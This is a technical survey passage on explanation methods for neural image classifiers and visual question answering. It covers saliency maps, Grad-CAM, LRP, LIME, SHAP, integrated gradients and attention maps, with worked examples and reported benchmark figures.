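When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". Pictures of single units can mislead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A deconvnet picture of that feature map would correctly show what the map responded to but would explain the output poorly.

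Occlusion comes close to a direct test of faithfulness, but it requires a separate run of the network for every position of the square, and it can miss evidence that occurs twice. If a picture shows two buses, covering either one may hardly change the score for "bus".

### Saliency maps and guided backpropagation

Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map needs only one backward pass. They started from a linear model, S(I) = wᵀI + b, in which the size of each weight in w directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights. For a colour image, the value of the map at row i and column j is

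M(i, j) = max over colour channels c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|, evaluated at I₀

Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect, so a pixel that would lower the "bus" score if brightened can look the same as one that would raise it.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that a deconvnet performs almost the same calculation as a gradient. The two differ only at rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. On the way back, the gradient calculation blocks the signal wherever the unit's original input was negative. The deconvnet ignores the original input and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation:

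| Original input to the unit | Signal coming back | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max pooling, so it had no switches, and deconvnet pictures of its higher layers were blurred. Guided backpropagation produced much sharper pictures. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither method computes a true gradient. Guided backpropagation discards active units that lower the output, as the second row of the table shows.

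*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrated another problem with the sharp pictures, using a photograph of a dog and a cat. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for "dog" as for "cat", so it could not explain why the network chose one over the other. Sharpness makes a map more plausible without making it more faithful to the model. Later researchers randomised networks' weights to test whether such maps depend on the model.

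### Class activation maps

AlexNet and many of its successors end in fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from all positions in the image, so it is hard to recover where a feature occurred. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to a single number. One layer of weights then turns those numbers into class scores.

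Let fₖ(x, y) be the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and wₖ its weight for the class in question. Using sums in place of averages, which changes only a constant factor, the class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ Σₓ,ᵧ fₖ(x, y)

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can also add over the feature maps first:

S = Σₓ,ᵧ M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

M is the class activation map (CAM). Its values add up exactly to the class score, so it accurately describes the network's last step. It is less precise about which parts of the image contributed to the score, because each value in a feature map depends on a large patch of pixels. Zhou and colleagues produced a heat map by simply enlarging M to the size of the photograph.

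An existing classifier needed rebuilding before it could produce these maps. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers and, in some networks, several convolutional layers as well, which gave them a finer map of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 positions. They then added a new convolutional layer and the pooling layer, and trained the result further on ImageNet. These are the classification errors on the validation images:

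| Network | Original, top-1 / top-5 | Rebuilt for CAM, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6% / 19.5% | 51.1% / 26.3% |
| AlexNet, with two extra convolutional layers | – | 44.9% / 20.9% |
| VGGnet | 31.2% / 11.4% | 33.4% / 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% / 11.3% | 35.0% / 13.2% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the usual loss in accuracy as 1 to 2%. That fits the top-5 figures, but the top-1 losses were 2 to 3 points, even excluding the first version of AlexNet. The maps also explain only the rebuilt network, so they don't explain why the original VGGnet made a mistake.

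### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to rebuild the network. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping or Grad-CAM, replaces CAM's learned weights with gradients. If Aᵏ is feature map k in the last convolutional layer, Z the number of positions in it and y the score to explain, the map's weight is the average gradient over all positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ,ⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

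The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions, with a semicolon between the rows. The first is [1, 0; 2, 0] with weight 0.5, and the second is [0, 3; 0, 1] with weight −0.2:

- First map times its weight: [0.5, 0; 1.0, 0]
- Second map times its weight: [0, −0.6; 0, −0.2]
- Sum: [0.5, −0.6; 1.0, −0.2]
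- After negatives are set to zero: [0.5, 0; 1.0, 0]

If y is the score for "bus", the left half of the image supports it, most strongly at the bottom. The right half counts against "bus", but in the finished map it looks the same as a region that has no effect.

In a network built for CAM, the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map, so averaging loses nothing and the weighted sum matches CAM up to a constant factor. In other networks, the gradients can vary by position. Suppose the weight of 0.5 is the average of the gradients [0.2, 0.8; 0.6, 0.4]. To a first approximation, the top-left value then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the score and the bottom-left value contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, six times as much. The Grad-CAM map shows it as only twice as much. Grad-CAM avoids CAM's loss of accuracy, but its map lacks the exact relation to the score that CAM's map has.

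Because y can be any output that has a gradient, the method also works on networks that write captions or answer questions. For a caption that mentioned a pizza and a man, the map covered both but not a woman nearby, whom the caption left out. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" covered the body, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap. Schwalbe and Finzel list Grad-CAM among the most prominent explanation methods in computer vision.

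Grad-CAM maps are coarse and can miss thin objects such as bicycles. For AlexNet and VGG-16, a version of VGGnet, they have only 14 by 14 positions. To add finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the maps by the guided backpropagation picture and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. This brings back guided backpropagation, which is not a true gradient.

### Finding the object

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls subjectivity a major limitation of such pictures, since the people who interpret them are usually the ones who invented the method. Localisation offered a more objective score. In the ImageNet localisation test, a method must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it that matches a box drawn by a person. To get this box from a heat map, researchers kept the strongest part of the map, such as everything above 15 or 20% of its maximum,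 and drew a box around the largest connected area.

The networks had learned only from category labels, without any boxes, yet the results were respectable. Zhou and colleagues' best top-5 localisation error on the test images was 37.1%, using a hand-designed rule for choosing boxes, and 42.9% without that rule. AlexNet trained with boxes reached 34.2%, and GoogLeNet trained with boxes 26.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several methods on VGG-16, using the validation images:

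| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM, on the rebuilt network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM did better than CAM on the top-1 measure and worse on the top-5 measure. Its top-1 lead seems to come from the classifier, since a box counts only if the label is also right. With Grad-CAM, the network labelled 69.6% of images correctly and got both the label and the box right for 43.5%. That is about 62% of the correctly labelled images, compared with about 64% for CAM.

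These results show that the networks' features contain information about where objects are, which the maps can recover. The test doesn't measure whether the maps are faithful, because it compares them with the object's position rather than with what the network used. If a classifier recognises buses by nearby bus shelters, a faithful map highlights the shelter and fails the test, while a method that outlines the most prominent object in any photograph would pass.

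Optimising for localisation can favour explanations that leave out part of the computation. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept the negative values in Grad-CAM, its top-1 localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% in a simpler version of the test. The negative values are evidence against the class, so a full explanation would include them. Simonyan and colleagues used a colour-based segmentation program to extend their saliency maps to the whole object, because the maps might cover only its most distinctive part. This helps to draw a box around the object, but it adds regions the network may not have used.

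An altered photograph of a dog and a cat shows the difference between localisation and explanation more clearly. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still covered the right animals, although the network now gave "dog" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but the two maps do not explain why the network classified the photograph as an airliner.

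Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by comparing heat maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order all regions identically and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These results support their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods, but 0.254 is still weak agreement. The occlusion maps are also an imperfect standard, since they vary with the size of the occluding square.

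A map can still be useful if someone follows it up with an experiment. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same. Accuracy on a more balanced test set then rose from 82% to 90%, and the maps shifted to white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

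## 2015 to 2018: dividing a prediction among the pixels

Gradient maps and class activation maps look alike, but a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, while a value in a class activation map is a share of the score. Class activation mapping could divide the score only because the last step of its network was a weighted sum. From 2015, several groups looked for ways to divide the score of any network among the pixels or regions of the image.

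The two quantities can be very different. Take a function with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of one input, x, to show that gradients can miss features on which the output depends. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because small changes in x leave the output at 1. Yet the output does depend on x, since it would have been 0 at x = 0. This is a simple case of the weakness that Baehrens and colleagues noted in 2009.

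### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from the score itself. Their method, LRP, treats the score as the relevance of the output unit and passes it back one layer at a time. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

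Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the activity of unit i multiplied by the weight from i to j. The sum runs over all units h that feed unit j. If unit j has relevance 2 and its three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1, they receive relevance 1.5, 1 and −0.5. A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above.

The shares always add up to the amount divided, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

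score = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (pixels)

This is the conservation property. It is exact only if units add no constant to their sums. Most units do add one, and in the full version of the rule these constants absorb some of the relevance.

A rule can conserve relevance and still produce a misleading map. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the score in proportion to the size of each contribution but ignores its sign, so every pixel appears to support the prediction, including those that counted against it. They therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

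The proportional rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, their sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 2 turns into 600 for one and −598 for the other. One remedy adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs part of the relevance. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights that the user chooses. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines the two, applying one rule to a network's last layer and the other to its convolutional layers. An LRP map therefore depends on the user's choice of rules and weights as well as on the network.

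### The horse classifier

LRP nevertheless produced one of the best-known findings in the field. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that classifies an image from statistics of its small local patterns. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs.

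The LRP maps for the neural network covered the horse and rider. The maps for the Fisher-vector classifier were often strongest in the lower left corner, over a small line of text crediting the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a source tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

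The name in the title comes from Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions, and failed when he couldn't see their faces. Accuracy figures cannot reveal this kind of fault if the test pictures have the same tags as the training pictures.

Looking through thousands of heat maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts the maps for a class into groups. For horses it found four: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide ones. It also found a fault in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that developers had added at the borders to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. People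 had missed this fault when they inspected the network's heat maps for all 20 classes.

The evidence is convincing mainly because experiments that cut and pasted the tag confirmed it was a cause, as the heat map had suggested. The tag was also an easy case for a heat map, because it stood alone in a corner and its location was enough to identify it.

### LIME

LRP needs access to every layer of a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that, like TREPAN, needs only the model's outputs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple surrogate g to the model f around a single input x:

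ξ(x) = arg min [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G

G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. Ω(g) measures how complex g is, and L measures how badly g imitates f on inputs close to x. For linear models, L is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy of the input, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of it remain, and πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like x. For an image, the procedure has five steps:

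1. Segment the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch off a random selection of segments by turning them grey, and repeat this many times.
3. Query the model with each altered picture and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Weight each result by how close the altered picture is to the original.
5. Select at most K segments and fit a linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

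Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for photographs, and explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes.

Like the horse classifier, a text model in the LIME paper relied on a misleading clue. The model sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it used words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In the paper's husky-and-wolf experiment, the misleading clue was snow.

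Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone, switching segments on and off cannot reveal that reason, since every segment has the tone. If the model is highly nonlinear even near x, no linear surrogate will be faithful. They considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting the surrogate introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

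### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose a driving network brakes if a bus is entering the lane or the car ahead has its brake lights on. This rule is "x₁ OR x₂", where an output of 1 means braking. In the street scene, both inputs are on. Covering only the bus or only the lights leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one input at a time gives both an importance of 0. Occlusion has the same problem when a picture contains two buses.

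The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, avoids this by adding the inputs one by one in every possible order and averaging what each adds. If the bus comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the lights then add nothing. If the lights come first, they add 1 and the bus adds nothing. Each therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For a set F of n features, the general formula is

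φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly S comes before i.

The values add up to 1, the full change in output, but an engineer couldn't use them to tell an OR network from an AND network. If the network braked only when both conditions held, each input would still get 0.5, because whichever came second would raise the output by 1.

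Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME and LRP, all approximate a prediction by a sum with one term per feature. They listed three properties that such a sum should have:

- Local accuracy: the terms add up to the model's output for the input in question.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
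- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's value does not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

LIME can violate local accuracy, as the braking example shows. Suppose its regression includes a constant and weights the four combinations of bus and lights equally. The best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which gives 1.25 when both are on, although the network's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that with different weights, the same kind of regression returns the Shapley values. These weights are infinite for the full picture and the empty one, so the fit must be exact at both. They called this method Kernel SHAP. It usually samples the combinations, because an image with 50 segments has 2⁵⁰ of them,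 more than a quadrillion.

The uniqueness proof assumes a fixed definition of an absent feature. A photograph has a value at every pixel, so v(S) depends on what replaces the missing pixels. If one person replaces them with grey and another with blur, they will get different Shapley values for the same prediction, and both sets will satisfy all three properties.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with absence by choosing one reference input, the baseline x′, which for images was usually completely black. They then added up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

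IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, this means brightening the photograph gradually from black and recording which pixels raise the score along the way.

For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path, up to x = 1, and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

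Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from axioms, because they found that experiments could not separate a bad explanation from a strange model. The main ones are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a value other than 0. A feature that never affects the output gets 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
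- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Symmetry: two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal attributions.

Gradients fail the first axiom, as the function above shows, and LRP fails the second. One network computes max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)), and another computes max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)). Their outputs are always equal, and at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 both are 1. If constants take no share of the relevance, LRP assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs of the first network but 2 and −1 to those of the second. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The difference in LRP's results may not be a defect if one wants to know how a network reached its output, since the two networks compute it in different steps.

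The axioms settled the choice of method less firmly than Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the claim of uniqueness, and they restore it with four different sets of axioms. Shapley values are also a reasonable alternative. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, integrated gradients from baseline 0 assign all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

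The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the axioms. In the one-input example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the attribution of x from 1 to 0, because the output is already 1 at the new baseline. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0 for every black pixel in an image, so those pixels get no credit. If a classifier recognised buses by their black tyres, the tyres would be blank on the map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, but noted that random noise fits this description as well as a black image does.

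Integrated gradients exposed a design error in a chemistry network when several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended the method to hidden units and tested the result by removing units, as Mozer and Smolensky had done thirty years earlier. On 100 ImageNet photographs, removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, highest-scoring first, changed its answer. Removing the ten filters ranked highest by a rival measure changed the answer for only 5 of the photographs.

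### Learned masks and random masks

Other methods built on occlusion. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) replaced the sliding grey square with a learned mask that determines where to blur each photograph. The search looks for a mask that lowers the class probability. Blurring the whole photograph would do that too, so the search also favours masks that blur a small area.

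Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used random masks and no search. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the procedure, the computer switches cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, shifts it slightly and multiplies it with the picture. After many such masks, the importance of pixel i is

aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) × Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

where M is the random mask, Mᵢ its value at pixel i, and x ⊙ M the masked picture. If mask values are only 0 or 1, this is the average score over all masks that keep the pixel. In the braking example, with masks that keep each region half the time, the bus and the lights both score 1. A region with no effect scores 0.75, because the network still brakes in three quarters of the masked pictures. Only differences within a RISE map are meaningful, unlike the values in a SHAP map, which are shares of a total.

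Petsiuk and colleagues reported that RISE beat existing methods on automatic scores, which measure how the output changes as pixels disappear or return.

All these methods run the network on altered images unlike real photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that a score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the network no longer predicts "bus" after part of a street scene is greyed out, the grey patch may have hidden the evidence for a bus, or its unfamiliarity alone may have disrupted the prediction.

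Blurring parts of an image partly solves the problem of showing the network unfamiliar images, since real photographs are sometimes out of focus. Integrated gradients also avoid patchwork images, because with a black baseline every image on the path is a darkened copy of the original, although the darkest ones hardly resemble normal photographs. Other researchers later retrained networks on masked images so that the masks would be familiar.

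Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP addresses the problem of unrealistic inputs more thoroughly, by filling in missing features with values that are likely given the ones that remain. To make the computation feasible, however, they mostly assumed that features are independent, which brings the unrealistic combinations back. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that even the exact version can give large values to features that the model ignores. Suppose buses and bus shelters always appeared together and a classifier used only the bus. Seeing a shelter would imply a bus, so the shelter would get as much credit as the bus, wrongly suggesting to a developer that the classifier relied on shelters.

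### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues then asked what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased, or whether it depends on the feature at all. They proved that complete and linear attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing on such questions.

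An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. For example, the function A(x) = x rises steadily, while B(x) rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both equal 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness forces the same attribution of 1 for each. But at x = 1, increasing x slightly raises A and lowers B. The plain gradient distinguishes them because it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

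The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user has to decide between two behaviours on the basis of an attribution alone. Then

(success rate when the first is true) + (success rate when the second is true) ≤ 1

where each rate is for the least favourable model. A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof requires a baseline outside the region of interest and a family of models flexible enough to bend as B does, which includes ordinary networks with ReLUs.

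Attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and compared what the attributions implied with the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people read heat maps by region, so the image result is less damaging than it sounds.

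They propose querying the model directly. To test whether an output depends on a watermark of ten pixels, one can change those pixels many times and watch the output. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries detect a dependence of the specified size over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features tested, so someone has to suspect the watermark first. Lapuschkin and colleagues had similarly used a heat map to find a suspicious feature and an altered photograph to test it.

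*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels nearly always are. Equally accurate networks can rely on different members of a correlated group, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change when developers retrain. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn which features matter in the world, but less so for an investigator asking why a particular car braked, who only needs to explain the network that was driving it.

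## 2015 to 2020: attention maps and step-by-step programs in visual question answering

A VQA model can often get the right answer from the question alone, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image. This made VQA well suited to testing explanation methods.

Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, date the first VQA dataset to 2014. According to *Visual Question Answering using Deep Learning* (2019), this was DAQUAR, which had only 1,449 images. A much larger one followed a year later under the plain name VQA. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They asked online workers for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. If n of the ten gave the same answer as the model, the model scores

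min(n / 3, 1)

so an answer that two people gave counts as two thirds correct. These are the results for free-form answers:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 29.66% |
| People, question only | 40.81% |
| Network, question only | 50.39% |
| Network, question and image | 57.75% |
| People, question and image | 83.30% |

The network given only the questions was more accurate than people who also saw only the questions. It had learned which answers were common in the dataset, whereas the people had to guess from general knowledge. Adding the image improved the network's accuracy by only 7 points, compared with more than 42 points for people.

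### Language priors

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) give examples of what a network could learn from the questions alone. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Some of this bias came from how Agrawal and colleagues had collected the data. The workers could see the picture while they wrote the questions, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

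Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested networks on 263 questions that were each paired with at least 25 images. A network without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, and two networks with attention did so on 42% and 40%. In another test, they cut off the second half of each question. The network without attention gave the same answer as it did to the full question 40% of the time, and the other two did so 49% and 45% of the time. Attention seems to have made the networks more responsive to the image but not to the whole question. Agrawal and colleagues observe that this behaviour is in a sense correct, since training rewards a network for matching the statistics of its data.

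Goyal and colleagues weakened the priors by looking for a second image for each question. Workers saw the question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. A network that ignores the image gives the same answer for both, so it must get at least one wrong. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image, for example because none of the 24 showed a banana that wasn't yellow.

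The new dataset, VQA v2, was about twice as large as the old one. MCB, the network that had won the 2016 VQA competition, scored 60.36% on the old images and 54.22% on the balanced ones. Retraining it on all the balanced data raised its score on the balanced images to 59.14%. MCB's lead over a network that received only the questions grew from 12 points to 16, so it probably came to rely more on the image.

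VQA v2 still had similar answers in its training and test questions. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data so that the priors would mislead. They grouped all questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" went into training, the test set might contain those with the answer "black". They called the result VQA-CP, for changing priors. All the models lost accuracy, even though they trained on the new training set:

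| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Network, question only | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Network with image, no attention | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| Stacked attention network | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| Neural module network | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

These drops don't prove that the networks ignored the image. A network that sensibly combines what a picture shows with knowledge of which answers are common will still lose accuracy if the common answers change. The comparison between networks is more informative. The one without attention lost 32 points, while the three below it in the table lost 23 to 27.

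### How attention works

The stacked attention network comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*. It answers a question in six steps:

1. A convolutional network divides the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 regions and produces a list of features vᵢ for each of the 196 regions.
2. A second network turns the question into a list of numbers q of the same length.
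3. A small network compares each region with the question and gives it a score: sᵢ = w · tanh(Avᵢ + Bq + b), where A, B, w and b hold weights learned in training.
4. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
5. The network adds up the region features by weight and then adds the question: u = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ + q.
6. A last layer uses u to score the candidate answers.

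"Stacked" means that the network repeats steps 3 to 5 with u in place of q. For the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first attention map covered the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it, and the second narrowed to the dogs. On DAQUAR, the second round raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, although the two maps look like two stages of reasoning.

Attention maps were attractive as explanations because the network already computes the weights pᵢ, whereas Grad-CAM or LIME adds a separate calculation afterwards. Driving researchers soon used them for steering networks too. But the weights are only one factor in the result.

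Suppose the regions of the street scene containing the bus, the bus shelter and the woman have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the map is brightest over the bus. Suppose also that the answer "no" depends on a single feature, whose value is 0.1 in the bus region and 3 in the shelter region. The bus contributes 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the answer and the shelter contributes 0.24 × 3 = 0.72, about ten times as much.

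Step 5 creates a more serious problem, because the question reaches the last layer without passing through the attention weights. A language prior can therefore produce the answer "no" while the map highlights the bus.

### Where people look

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, compared attention maps with the regions that people considered important. They showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and asked them to sharpen the parts needed to answer it, by rubbing over them with the mouse. They tried three versions of the task and tested each by showing the partly sharpened pictures to other people:

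| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture and the answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, the answer and the original picture | 71.2% |

People who saw the original picture reached 80.0% accuracy, so the second version preserved nearly all the information needed to answer the questions. Workers who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for instance after finding two of three players. Das and colleagues used the second version to collect maps for almost 60,000 question-image pairs.

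They then ranked the regions of each picture by importance and compared the rankings. The correlation between two people's maps averaged 0.623. Maps from the stacked attention network and a newer model had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.26 with people's maps. A program that predicts where people look in a photograph when they have no question to answer reached 0.497.

That result looks worse for the networks than it is, because people tend to ask about things in the middle of a picture. A map that favours the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues left out the human maps that resembled the centre map, the question-free program's correlation fell to −0.063 and the networks' correlations were between 0.038 and 0.114, so the networks' maps did reflect the question, but only weakly.

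The study measures plausibility. The low correlations show that the networks' maps differed from people's, but they don't show whether the networks' maps described what the networks computed.

### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute over that question was about text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts, answer questions about them or compare two sentences. Most were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains an output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the output.

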